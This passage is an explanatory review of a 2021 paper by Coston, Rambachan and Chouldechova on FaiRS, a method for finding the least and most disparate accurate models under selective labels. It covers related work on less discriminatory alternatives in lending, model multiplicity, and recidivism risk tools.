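# Alexandra Chouldechova and co-authors on fairness across the set of good models under selective labels

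## The question the paper asks and the ideas behind it

Banks, courts, hospitals and child-welfare agencies use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, commit another crime, fall ill or come to harm. Such a risk assessment turns the institution's records on a person into a score, usually a probability, which informs a decision. Average scores often differ between groups, such as Black and white defendants or loan applicants from poor and rich districts. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study these gaps, and many have built methods for training a new model that meets a chosen standard of fairness.

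Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, asked whether an institution that already has a working model could switch to another that predicts about as well and has smaller gaps between groups. They call the existing model the benchmark model, because alternatives must match its accuracy. Their algorithm, Fairness in the Rashomon Set (FaiRS), finds the least and the most disparate models among all those that are accurate enough. They designed it for decision makers, such as a bank that wants a better model to replace an old credit score, and for auditors, such as a financial regulator that wants to know whether the gaps in somebody else's model were avoidable.

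The three, who came from different fields, presented the work at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Coston was then a doctoral student in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, with Chouldechova as one of her two advisers. She is now an assistant professor of statistics at UC Berkeley. Ashesh Rambachan was in Harvard's economics department. Alexandra Chouldechova has a doctorate in statistics from Stanford and was a professor at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College from 2014 to 2024, according to her Microsoft Research staff biography, *Alex Chouldechova*. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), which she wrote with Anthis, Cha and colleagues, lists her at Microsoft Research in New York as of April 2026.

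Much of Chouldechova's earlier work concerned risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Her 2017 article *Fair prediction with disparate impact* examined bias in tools that predict reoffending, and why such a tool cannot in general meet several fairness standards at once. She also helped develop, deploy and evaluate a prediction tool for the child-welfare office of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh.

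### The Rashomon effect

The hope of finding a fairer model without any real loss of accuracy depends on the fact that a class of models often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling*, after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but give very different accounts of what happened.

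Breiman's simplest example is a regression in which an analyst wants the best equation that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. The analyst usually keeps the equation with the smallest error, but many others generally come within 1% of that error, and they may share few variables with the chosen one. Breiman saw the same thing in other kinds of model. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

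Breiman was worried about explanation. If three equations fit equally well and each implies a different list of important variables, analysts cannot tell from the data which list is right. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, likewise concludes that analysts would be unable to tell which model generated the data. The effect is more welcome for fairness. Equally accurate models may still score individuals differently, and if those differences line up with group membership, the institution can choose among models with different gaps between groups, a choice it may not have known it had. In some settings, though, every accurate model might have nearly the same gap, and finding out requires a search.

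Four years before the ICML paper, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017) showed in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* that two models with similar accuracy can disagree about many individual people. They compared COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, with a simple count of prior offenses as predictors of whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. With cutoffs that labelled roughly 40% of defendants high-risk in each case, COMPAS was right 66% of the time and the count 64%, but the two disagreed on 32% of all cases.

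Chouldechova and G'Sell then looked for groups of defendants where the two predictors differed on fairness. For each predictor, they calculated the false positive rate, the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend, and measured the gap in that rate between Black and white defendants. They then took the difference between the two predictors' gaps. An algorithm split the defendants by the characteristic across which this difference varied most significantly, then kept splitting the resulting groups until no further split passed a statistical test or the groups became too small.

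It found seven subgroups, defined by age, sex and the seriousness of the charge. Among men under 25, the racial gap was large for COMPAS and almost zero for the count of priors, a difference of about 18 percentage points. Among men over 45 facing felony charges, the gap was about 11 points larger for the count than for COMPAS. The overall figures showed neither pattern. The 2021 method compares averages over whole groups, so a replacement model that narrows the overall gap could still widen it for some subgroups.

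### The set of good models

The step from 2017 to 2021 is from two given models to all the models in some class. The user first picks the class, for instance all logistic regressions on a certain list of features. Then comes a loss function, which measures how far a prediction falls from the outcome. In a simple version the loss is the absolute difference, so that a score of 0.2 costs 0.2 if the applicant repays and 0.8 if the applicant defaults. Averaging over the whole population gives the model's average loss. The set of good models contains every model *f* in the class for which

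loss(*f*) ≤ ε,

where ε is the loss tolerance, the highest average loss a model may have and still count as good. Coston and colleagues suggest tying ε to the benchmark:

ε = (1 + δ) × loss(benchmark),

with δ between 0 and 1. If the benchmark's average loss is 0.100 and δ is 0.01, a good model may have an average loss of up to 0.101. Defined this way, the set also goes by the name of Rashomon set.

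Breiman judged models by how close they came to the best one available, but the benchmark here is the model already in use. If that model is mediocre, the standard is lenient and the set of good models is large. This suits the question, because an institution defending its current model can hardly demand that the alternatives be more accurate.

FaiRS requires only the benchmark model's average loss, whereas post-processing methods adjust an existing model's predictions and so require access to each one. The benchmark can therefore be a trade secret, built on features the auditor has never seen, and it need not belong to the class of models the auditor searches.

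The choice of model class matters because the search can only find models within it. Chouldechova and G'Sell illustrate this with a second, hypothetical example, in which a lender approves people whom a model predicts to have high incomes. Adding race and marital status to the inputs raised approval rates for both sexes overall. Among married people with more than a high-school education, it narrowed the gap between men and women and even reversed it. Whether a lender may use such inputs is a legal matter, but searches with and without them can give different answers about how small the gap can get.

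### Measuring the gap

In the 2021 paper, predictive disparity is the difference between two groups' average scores. The user chooses which members of each group to include in the averages. Suppose a lender's model scores ten applicants from each of two districts, and a higher score means a higher predicted risk of default. Suppose also, for now, that we know who would default if given a loan.

| | Would default | Would repay | All ten applicants |
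|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 2 people, average score 0.50 | 8 people, average score 0.10 | average score 0.18 |
| District B | 4 people, average score 0.50 | 6 people, average score 0.20 | average score 0.32 |
| Gap (B minus A) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Statistical parity requires equal average scores across all borrowers in districts A and B, and this model misses it by 0.14. Balance for the positive class requires equal averages among people who have the predicted outcome, which here is default. The model meets this standard exactly. Balance for the negative class requires equal averages among people who do not default. The model misses this by 0.10, giving these borrowers a higher average risk score in district B than in district A.

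If the lender fixed that last problem by lowering the average for district B's repayers to 0.10, the district's overall average would drop to 0.26. That is still 0.08 above district A, only because more people in B would default. The three measures can therefore give different results for the same model, so a user of FaiRS has to decide which one matters before starting the search.

The same formula also works for one group alone. A lender could search the good models for the one that gives a historically disadvantaged group the lowest average risk score, regardless of the other group's average.

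All of these measures compare only averages, so they are weaker than the textbook definitions. Strictly, statistical parity requires the entire distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. If everyone in district A scores 0.3, while half the applicants in district B score 0.1 and half score 0.5, the averages match. But a lender that turns down anyone above 0.4 will reject half of district B and nobody in district A. Coston and colleagues correctly describe their focus on averages as a common relaxation, but a disparity of zero on their measure does not guarantee equal treatment at any particular cutoff.

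### Fixing the loss instead of the gap

Most methods for fair prediction have the user name an acceptable disparity and then look for the most accurate model that respects it. Coston and colleagues turn this around. The user names an acceptable loss, and the search is for the model with the smallest disparity, or the largest:

- the usual problem: minimise loss(*f*) subject to a limit on disparity(*f*);
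- the 2021 problem: minimise or maximise disparity(*f*) subject to loss(*f*) ≤ ε.

Chouldechova and her co-authors credit an earlier method with a similar reversal for one measure of fairness. Their method covers a much wider range of measures, and it handles numerical predictions as well as yes-or-no ones.

Their reason is that a lender would struggle to say what gap between two groups' average risk scores is acceptable, but can easily say what default rate it will tolerate among the loans it approves. This seems right about lenders, though the example does not quite fit the formula. A default rate among approved loans depends on who gets approved, while ε limits the average prediction error across all applicants. The lender would still have to translate its tolerable default rate into a value of ε.

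Solving the usual problem at every possible limit would trace out much the same trade-off between accuracy and disparity, so for the decision maker the reversal mainly changes which number to supply. The auditor gains more, because minimising and maximising disparity gives the whole range that good models can have, and the auditor can see where the benchmark falls in it. The range is signed, so a negative minimum means that some good model gives the second group the lower average. A decision maker usually wants the gap as close to zero as possible, and for that purpose FaiRS minimises its absolute size.

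### Missing outcomes

The lending example assumed that the lender knows who would default. In practice, the lender finds out only about the people it lent to. A rejected applicant has no loan to default on, so the records show no outcome for that person. This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. It also arises in criminal justice.

The lender can still compute a score for every applicant, including those it rejected, so it can measure statistical parity. Balance for the positive or negative class is harder to measure, because it requires grouping people by an outcome that is missing for many of them. Average loss also depends on the missing outcomes, and it determines which models count as good, so the problem affects every version of the question, even the one about statistical parity.

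Coston and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes instead of taking the simpler approach of training and testing only on approved applicants. The lender approved those applicants because they looked safe, but it will use the new model on everyone who applies. The estimates rely on an assumption called selection on observables, which means that among people with the same recorded features, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would default.

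### The legal terms

The auditor's version of the question comes from discrimination law. A neutral practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Pandya (2026), in *In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination*, describes a rule of thumb for US employment law that federal agencies agreed on in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants would fall below that threshold, since 35 is 70% of 50.

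An institution whose practice produces such a disparity can plead business necessity, the defence that it needs the practice for a legitimate purpose. A challenger can answer that defence by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with less disparate impact. Financial regulators already do a version of this when they investigate whether a lender could have made more loans to minority applicants without affecting default rates.

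The set of good models gives the reply a numerical form. "About as well" means within a loss tolerance, "less disparate impact" means a smaller predictive disparity, and the auditor searches for a model that meets both conditions. Coston and colleagues argue that if such a model exists, the benchmark is difficult to justify on grounds of business necessity. They present this as one possible way to formalize the legal idea, and their caution is warranted because an institution's legitimate purposes may include things that average prediction error does not capture.

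## Searching the good models for the smallest and largest disparity

Suppose for now that the institution knows every outcome. It can then compute any model's average loss and predictive disparity, but it cannot check the models one by one, because even a linear regression on two features has infinitely many possible coefficients. FaiRS searches for the good models with the smallest and largest disparity without checking every model.

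### Setting up the search

The user first chooses a model class, which can be any class that FaiRS can train repeatedly on reweighted data. At a fixed loss tolerance, expanding the class can widen the range of disparities but not narrow it, because the larger class still contains every good model from the smaller one.

The mathematical guarantee requires that moving a score by 0.01 never change the loss by more than 0.01. Users can rescale common losses, such as squared error, to meet this condition.

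The loss tolerance is harder to defend because the mathematics doesn't determine it. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of US lenders, a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. Coston and colleagues ran some of their searches at 1%, 5% and 10% above the benchmark's loss, which shows how much disparity each increase in the tolerance removes.

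Last, the user picks the disparity measure. FaiRS can handle gaps in average scores and also the gap in average loss, which is large when a model predicts much less accurately for one group than for the other.

After making these choices, an auditor runs FaiRS twice, to find the smallest and largest disparity, while a decision maker runs it once, to find the smallest absolute disparity.

### Mixing models

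Suppose the class held only three models.

| Model | Average loss | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| A (benchmark) | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.110 | 0.02 |

With a 1% tolerance, the limit is again 0.101. C is over it, so the best single model is B, with a disparity of 0.12. FaiRS can do better because it also considers randomised models, which pick one of several models by chance each time they score a person. The loss and disparity of such a mixture are weighted averages of those of its parts. B is 0.006 under the limit and C is 0.009 over it, so a mixture of 60% B and 40% C lands exactly on the limit:

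loss = 0.6 × 0.095 + 0.4 × 0.110 = 0.101

disparity = 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.08

No other mixture of the three has a lower disparity within the limit. The highest disparity within the limit is A's, at 0.20. The range is therefore 0.08 to 0.20, and the benchmark's disparity is the worst in that range.

A bank that doesn't want to score loan applicants by lottery can instead give each applicant the weighted average of the two models' scores. The disparity stays the same, and the average loss cannot rise if the loss function is convex, as squared and absolute error are. But the averaged model may fall outside the chosen class. For example, the average of two logistic regressions is generally not a logistic regression.

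### How FaiRS finds the mixture

Arithmetic is enough to compare three models, but when there are infinitely many, FaiRS first has to find promising candidates. It does this by turning the problem into a series of ordinary classification tasks. Coston and colleagues adapted this approach from work by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues on the usual problem of minimising loss under a fairness limit.

The algorithm replaces each score with a set of yes-or-no answers, one per cutoff. A threshold classifier outputs yes if the score is at least as high as the cutoff. The experiments on lending and criminal justice used 40 cutoffs, from 1/40 to 1 in steps of 1/40. A score of 0.31 meets 12 of them, so the share of yes answers is 0.30, which is the score rounded down to the grid. Each yes is assigned a cost, which reflects how much the loss changes when the score passes that cutoff. Averaging these costs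 recovers the loss, apart from a constant and a small rounding error. With 40 cutoffs, the paper's bound on the error in the disparity is 0.05, though much of the rounding error should cancel out between the two groups. A finer grid reduces the error but increases the number of cases, which is already 40,000 for 1,000 people and 40 cutoffs.

FaiRS then folds the limit on loss into the quantity it minimises. Mathematicians call the result a Lagrangian:

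*L* = disparity + λ × (loss − ε)

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of excess loss. If λ is 5, *L* is 0.12 − 5 × 0.006 = 0.09 for B and 0.02 + 5 × 0.009 = 0.065 for C, so C is the better choice. If λ is 10, *L* is 0.06 for B and 0.11 for C, so B is better. The two tie when λ is about 6.67, where *L* is 0.08 for both, the same as the disparity of the best mixture.

The algorithm finds the right λ by adjusting it repeatedly. In each round it trains the model that makes *L* smallest at the current λ, which is a classification task with a weight on each case. It then raises λ if that model's loss is over the limit and lowers λ if the loss is under it. The update rule, called exponentiated gradient, keeps λ between zero and a preset maximum. Textbooks describe this as a game between two players, one choosing models to make *L* small and the other choosing λ to make it large. In the example,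 λ would hover around 6.67 while the algorithm switched between B and C, choosing B in about 60% of rounds over the long run. FaiRS stops when neither player could change *L* in its favour by more than a small set amount. It returns a random mixture of all the models it has trained.

Coston and colleagues allowed up to 500 rounds. On 3,607 people, a run took between 7 and 24 minutes on a 2012 laptop.

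A mixture of several hundred models is awkward to store and explain. FaiRS therefore finishes with a linear program that reweights the trained models to minimise disparity within the loss limit. Because the loss limit is the only constraint on the weights besides having to add up to 1, at most two models are needed for an optimal mixture.

To minimise the absolute disparity, FaiRS introduces an extra variable that must be at least as large as both the disparity and its negative, and minimises it. Suppose C's disparity were −0.30 instead of 0.02. Minimising the signed disparity would still give a mix of 60% B and 40% C, now with a disparity of −0.048. Minimising the absolute disparity would reduce C's share to about 29% and bring the disparity to zero.

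### What the theorem guarantees

FaiRS runs on a sample, but the institution cares about the population. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, with high probability, either FaiRS returns a mixture whose population loss is at most slightly over the limit and whose population disparity is at most slightly above the lowest possible within the limit, or it returns nothing and no mixture in the class meets the limit. The second outcome can happen because the benchmark may come from outside the class.

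How large an error "slightly" allows depends on the amount of data. The error in the loss depends on the total number of people. The error in the disparity has a separate term for each group, and in the best case each term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that group's size. With 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, the terms are on the scale of 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so more data on the larger group would barely reduce the error in the disparity.

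The problem is worse with balance for the positive class, which counts only people who actually have the outcome being predicted. If a small district has 1,000 applicants and 2% of them default, that group is 20 people and its error term is on the scale of 0.22.

The theorem also requires a model class that is not too flexible for the amount of data, such as lasso or ridge regression, two kinds of linear regression that penalise large coefficients. It assumes that the algorithm solves each round's classification task exactly, but the experiments used a faster least-squares shortcut. Coston and colleagues found that the shortcut generally worked well but lost some performance, depending on the dataset and the disparity measure. An auditor who finds a fairer model can check it on fresh data, so the shortcut doesn't make that result less reliable. But it does make a failed search weaker evidence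 that no fairer model exists.

### A test on crime rates

The paper's supplement includes a test with no missing outcomes. It uses the Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,994 US communities, to predict each community's violent crime rate. Coston and colleagues used half the data for training and half for testing. Their benchmark was the linear regression with the lowest squared error, and they used FaiRS to shrink the gap in average predictions between majority-white and majority-non-white communities. A negative gap means that majority-white communities get lower predictions.

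| Model | Test loss | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.0101 | −0.339 |
| FaiRS, 1% tolerance | 0.0103 | −0.299 |
| FaiRS, 5% tolerance | 0.0105 | −0.286 |
| FaiRS, 10% tolerance | 0.0108 | −0.266 |

With a 1% loss tolerance, the gap fell by about 12%. Raising the tolerance to 10%, the largest used, brought the total reduction to about 21%, so the 1% tolerance achieved more than half of that. The rises in test loss are no bigger than the standard errors of the losses, which are 0.0007 to 0.0008. But the tolerance applies to the training data, and on the test data the "1%" model's loss was about 2% higher than the benchmark's. Anyone who promises a regulator a certain tolerance should check it on held-out data.

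Coston and colleagues present this as a success, and the method worked as intended. But nearly four-fifths of the gap remained even at the loosest tolerance, so there seems to be no accurate model with a small gap among linear regressions on these features.

### Later ways to search

For some simple classes of model, researchers can now list every good model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) was the first to do this for small decision trees on real data. A full list lets the user compare any property of the models afterwards, but it can be enormous. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) found that, for models made of if-then rules, a representative sample may be enough to study fairness.

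Other researchers also searched for the extremes, but replaced the repeated game with integer programming, which is optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) minimised disparities such as the largest gap in false negative rates between groups, with hard limits on the model's error rates, and applied the method to consumer finance data. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) searched scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for each feature and compare the total with a cutoff. Their program has a variable for each person that is one if the model gets that person wrong and zero otherwise, and the average of these variables must stay within the limit.

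Langlade and colleagues count actual mistakes. They criticise earlier methods, including FaiRS, for using smooth substitutes such as logistic loss, which they say make the set of good models look smaller than it is. The criticism is fair if the institution only needs a yes-or-no answer, but a loss on the score itself is the right measure if it needs a probability, for instance to set an interest rate. Within 1% of the best training accuracy, Langlade and colleagues found models ranging from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable towards a protected group, and requiring simpler models narrowed that range.

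Integer programming can also prove that no better model exists in the class, which FaiRS cannot do in practice, but the proof may take too long. In a 2026 study of prison releases, described below, the solver had two hours for each search and never reached a proven optimum.

### Deciding when to stop

Many developers use a simpler method, retraining a model many times with different random choices and keeping the fairest of the good models. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when they can stop. The developer sets the cost of training one more model and the value of reducing disparity by one unit, and can stop once the expected reduction from another model is worth less than its cost.

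The developer does not know that expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it that holds with high probability no matter when the search stops. They multiply a limit on the chance that the next model beats the best so far by a limit on how much better it could be. Without further assumptions, the second limit is the whole remaining disparity. At 95% confidence, the chance of improvement is at most about 11% after 61 models and 1% after 1,001. If the best model so far has a disparity of 0.10, the expected reduction from one more model is at most about 0.011 and 0.001, respectively.

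The actual gains were much smaller. Across three public datasets and three kinds of model, they dropped to hundredths of a percent per new model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The stopping rule usually trained tens of models more than needed, and it did worse for logistic regression and on mortgage data. The extra models cost little because each took a fraction of a cent to train. But Hays and colleagues used samples of only 3,000 records, and they warn that lenders with far more data may see different results.

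The certificate covers only one training procedure. If a thousand retrained models all have a gap near 0.10, retraining again is unlikely to produce a much smaller one, but a search that directly targets low disparity might still find a model with a gap of 0.05. The method also assumes that each model is drawn independently, so it cannot yet certify a search like FaiRS, in which each round depends on earlier ones.

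### Whether the choice is arbitrary

All these methods rely on model multiplicity, which creates a problem for the people the models score. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how a lender can justify rejecting an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. The lender cannot cite accuracy as the reason. They add that, in theory, such a model exists for every applicant, although a developer may not be able to find it.

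Black and colleagues recommend that developers choose a model deliberately and record their reasons. A developer would first set a "meta-rule", for example at least 95% accuracy and nearly equal true positive rates across groups. If several models still qualify, the developer could take a majority vote, draw a model at random for each person, or draw one model at random and use it for everyone. Black and colleagues recommend the vote for a central authority such as a government, which has to be consistent. They suggest drawing a model for each person when decisions are frequent and low-stakes, such as which advertisement to show.

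Choosing the least disparate good model is a deliberate rule of this kind, so an institution that uses FaiRS has a reason for its choice. But that reason is about groups and may not satisfy a person who loses out under the chosen model. Using a FaiRS mixture as a lottery introduces the kind of randomness that Black and colleagues reserve for low-stakes decisions, which is another argument for averaging the scores.

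Another response is to make the models agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, repeatedly take the two models that disagree most, find which one predicts worse where they disagree, and correct it. This often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. Correcting the models this way before searching for a fairer one would remove much of the variety that the search depends on.

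How serious the objection is depends on how often good models disagree in practice. In theory, two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about 20% of them. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured the disagreement for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It estimates whether a prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. They built a dataset of about 17,500 releases and extended Langlade and colleagues' method to look for scoring systems with small gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score.

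The search produced 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps. On 1,881 releases from 2019, two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models weighted the features quite differently but mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people close to the cutoff.

This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because for the other 30%, more than 500 people, the label depended on which model the prison service picked. The 78 models are also only a sample of the good ones, and Singh and Castillo leave open whether another good model would change the label of someone on whom all 78 agree.

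For the disputed cases, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table compares average results over ten runs for this policy, RisCanvi, and the new scoring systems before the search for smaller gaps.

| Test result (%) | RisCanvi | New scoring systems | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|
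| Accuracy | 71.5 | 64.6 | 71.2 |
| False positive rate | 5.2 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| False negative rate | 84.3 | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| Largest gap in false positive rates | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 15.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

RisCanvi missed 84.3% of the people who went on to reoffend, while the lowest-risk policy missed 31.1%. But the policy also wrongly labelled 27.8% of non-reoffenders as reoffenders, compared with 5.2% under RisCanvi. It missed about 290 fewer reoffenders and raised about 300 more false alarms, so total accuracy hardly changed. Although the policy is meant to favour prisoners, it would flag far more of them than the current tool does, and is lenient only compared with the new scoring systems.

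Most of the reduction in the gaps between groups came from replacing RisCanvi with a newly trained model. The search and the lowest-risk policy together cut the gap in false positive rates from 2.5 to 0.5 points and left the gap in false negative rates unchanged. The policy also benefited somewhat from the training data, in which about 55% of people reoffended, compared with 29% in the test year. The five years had not yet passed for people released recently, so the training data included only those of them who had already reoffended. Singh and Castillo give this shortage of non-reoffenders as one reason taking the lowest score works well.

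## Correcting for outcomes that were never observed

FaiRS, as described so far, needs an outcome for every person in the data, but a lender has outcomes only for the loans it funded. The missing outcomes affect the two balance measures and average loss, which every search depends on. They don't affect the measurement of statistical parity.

### Three treatments

The simplest approach is to train and test on funded loans alone. Credit analysts call this the "known good-bad" approach, because it keeps only the applicants who are known to have repaid or defaulted. Coston and colleagues compare it with two methods that use an outcome model, trained on funded loans, to estimate the probability of default from the recorded features. Reject inference by extrapolation (RIE) keeps the real outcome of each funded loan, 0 or 1, and gives each unfunded applicant the model's estimate. Interpolation and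 extrapolation (IE) gives every applicant the estimate, including those whose outcome the lender knows.

IE replaces even the observed outcomes with estimated risks because a single 0 or 1 is a noisy measure of a person's risk. If ten identical borrowers each have a 10% risk and one defaults, IE gives all ten the value 0.1. The drawback is that mistakes in the outcome model also affect funded applicants.

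If funded and unfunded applicants with the same features are equally risky, a very flexible model will learn the right risks even when trained only on funded loans. A linear regression can't fit everyone, so when trained only on funded loans, it will be most accurate for the kinds of people the lender usually funds. Testing either kind of model only on funded loans is misleading, because the averages describe funded applicants rather than all applicants.

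### The assumptions and the formula

RIE and IE rest on two assumptions. The first is selection on observables, which fails if, for example, a loan officer rejected someone because of an interview remark that was never recorded. The second is positivity, which means that the probability of funding is above 0 for every combination of features. (The paper misprints this as "> 1".) If a lender never funds people with a recent bankruptcy, its records contain nothing about how such people repay, and the outcome model can only extrapolate from other borrowers.

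Under these assumptions, the default rate among funded applicants with features *x* equals the default rate among all applicants with those features. Call this rate μ(*x*). The average score of would-be defaulters in group 1 is then

E[*f* | *Y*\* = 1, *A* = 1] = E[*f* μ | *A* = 1] / E[μ | *A* = 1],

where *f* is the score, *Y*\* = 1 means that the person would default, and *A* = 1 means that the person belongs to group 1. Nobody can observe the left side directly, but the right side needs only scores and estimated risks. It counts each applicant as a fraction of a defaulter, so a person with a 50% risk counts as half of one. For balance for the negative class, the weight is 1 − μ instead of μ.

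The formula also holds only if group membership adds no information about default beyond the features. An analyst can avoid this requirement by including group membership in the outcome model, even if the final model can't use it.

Theorem 2 extends the earlier guarantee for FaiRS to missing outcomes, but it assumes the algorithm receives the true μ. In practice the user has only an estimate. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the estimate will affect the guarantee, but they don't work out by how much. Rare outcomes weaken the guarantee even with the true μ. The proof for balance for the positive class divides the bound on the error in the disparity by the lower of the two groups' default rates, so a default rate of 2% makes the bound fifty times larger. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

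### A worked example

Suppose a lender has two kinds of applicant and 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Score | Default risk | Share funded | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.2 | 0.1 | 90% | 60 people | 80 people |
| High-risk | 0.6 | 0.5 | 25% | 40 people | 20 people |

Across all applicants, the average score is 0.36 in group 1 and 0.28 in group 0, a gap of 0.08. The lender funds 54 low-risk and 10 high-risk people in group 1, and 72 low-risk and 5 high-risk people in group 0. Among funded applicants, the averages are about 0.263 and 0.226, a gap of 0.037. The gap shrinks because the lender has turned away most of the high-risk applicants, who are the source of it.

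Now take the people in group 1 who would default if they got a loan. On average there are 6 among the low-risk applicants and 20 among the high-risk ones, so their average score is

(6 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.6) / 26 = 0.508.

The formula above gives the same number. The funded loans include, on average, 5.4 low-risk and 5 high-risk defaulters, whose average score is 0.392. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

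| | All applicants | Funded only |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores | 0.080 | 0.037 |
| Would-be defaulters, group 1 average | 0.508 | 0.392 |
| Would-be defaulters, group 0 average | 0.422 | 0.303 |
| Gap among would-be defaulters | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Gap among would-be repayers | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| Average squared error | 0.148 | 0.117 |

In the funded data, the gap between the two groups' averages is nearly right for would-be defaulters, but only because both averages are too low by about 0.12. For repayers, the gap is too small by more than half. No simple rule can correct the funded-only figures, because the size and direction of the error depend on the measure.

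The last row affects the choice of loss tolerance. IE compares scores with estimated risks instead of actual outcomes. Every score in this example is 0.1 away from the true risk, so the squared error under IE is 0.010 if the outcome model is perfect. The error against actual outcomes is 0.148 because it also includes the unpredictable part of whether each person defaults. A 1% tolerance therefore allows the error to rise by 0.0001 under IE but by about 0.0015 against actual outcomes, so it is about 15 times stricter under IE. Someone who uses IE should probably set the tolerance as an absolute amount.

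Both versions rank models the same way under squared error, but not always under absolute error. For people with a 10% risk, a score of 0.1 matches the risk exactly, but a score of 0 has a lower average absolute error against actual outcomes (0.10 instead of 0.18). Absolute error is therefore a poor choice with RIE or IE.

### The Commonwealth Bank experiment

Coston and colleagues tested the three treatments on 7,414 personal loan applications that new customers submitted to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. They aimed to predict default while shrinking the gap in average scores between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. Disadvantaged regions were those in the worst-off quarter on a census index. People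 from these regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those with funded loans.

The real outcomes of unfunded applicants are unknown, so Coston and colleagues tested the methods on simulated outcomes. They trained one random forest to predict funding and another to predict default among funded loans, using a separate 20% sample of the bank's roughly 360,000 applications. They used the forests' probabilities to draw a simulated funding decision and outcome for each applicant. Each method was trained only on the outcomes of applicants with simulated funding, but could be tested on everyone's.

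For each treatment, the benchmark was the linear regression with the lowest squared error, and FaiRS searched for a linear model with a smaller absolute gap. Two other methods served as comparisons. The first, fairlearn, is a software package that minimises loss under a fairness limit. It could not handle missing outcomes, so it learned from funded loans alone. The second, Target-Fair Covariate Shift (TFCS), is an earlier method that Coston helped develop. It gives more weight to funded applicants who resemble the unfunded ones, while penalising unfairness.

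Coston and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the AUC, the probability that a random defaulter gets a higher score than a random repayer. Across all applicants in the test data, FaiRS with RIE or IE reduced the gap while keeping an AUC comparable to the benchmarks'. It also had a smaller gap than TFCS, with a comparable AUC. RIE and IE had a higher AUC than every model trained on funded loans alone, and only one of those models, from fairlearn, had a smaller gap.

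When Coston and colleagues tested the same models on funded applicants only, the gaps looked smaller for every method, and the AUC of TFCS and the funded-only models looked better than it was. A bank that checks its model only against the loans it made could therefore conclude that the model is fairer and more accurate than it is.

When FaiRS learned from funded loans alone, its model had a larger gap on the test data than the benchmark it was supposed to improve on, although the gap had shrunk among funded applicants in the training data. Coston and colleagues think this improvement probably did not carry over to new data. The small sample may have contributed. If simulated funding matched the real rates, the funded training data contained only about 430 people from disadvantaged regions, compared with more than 1,000 in the full training data. The difference between funded applicants and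 all applicants may also have contributed.

The experiment shows that the correction can work when its assumptions are true, but not whether they are true of real lending. Simulated funding and default depended only on recorded features, so selection on observables was guaranteed. The outcome model was a random forest with the same settings as the one that generated the outcomes, which probably made them easier to estimate than real ones. The simulated defaults were probably also far more common than real ones, because the forest that generated them was trained on data with most of the repayers removed, and the paper mentions no later adjustment. The experiment used only the gap in average scores, so it didn't test the formula for the balance measures.

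Selection on observables is doubtful in real lending. At this bank, a loan was funded only if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted the terms. Even if the bank based its approvals only on the recorded features, applicants may have declined for reasons it didn't know about, such as a better offer elsewhere or worries about their job.

### When the assumption fails

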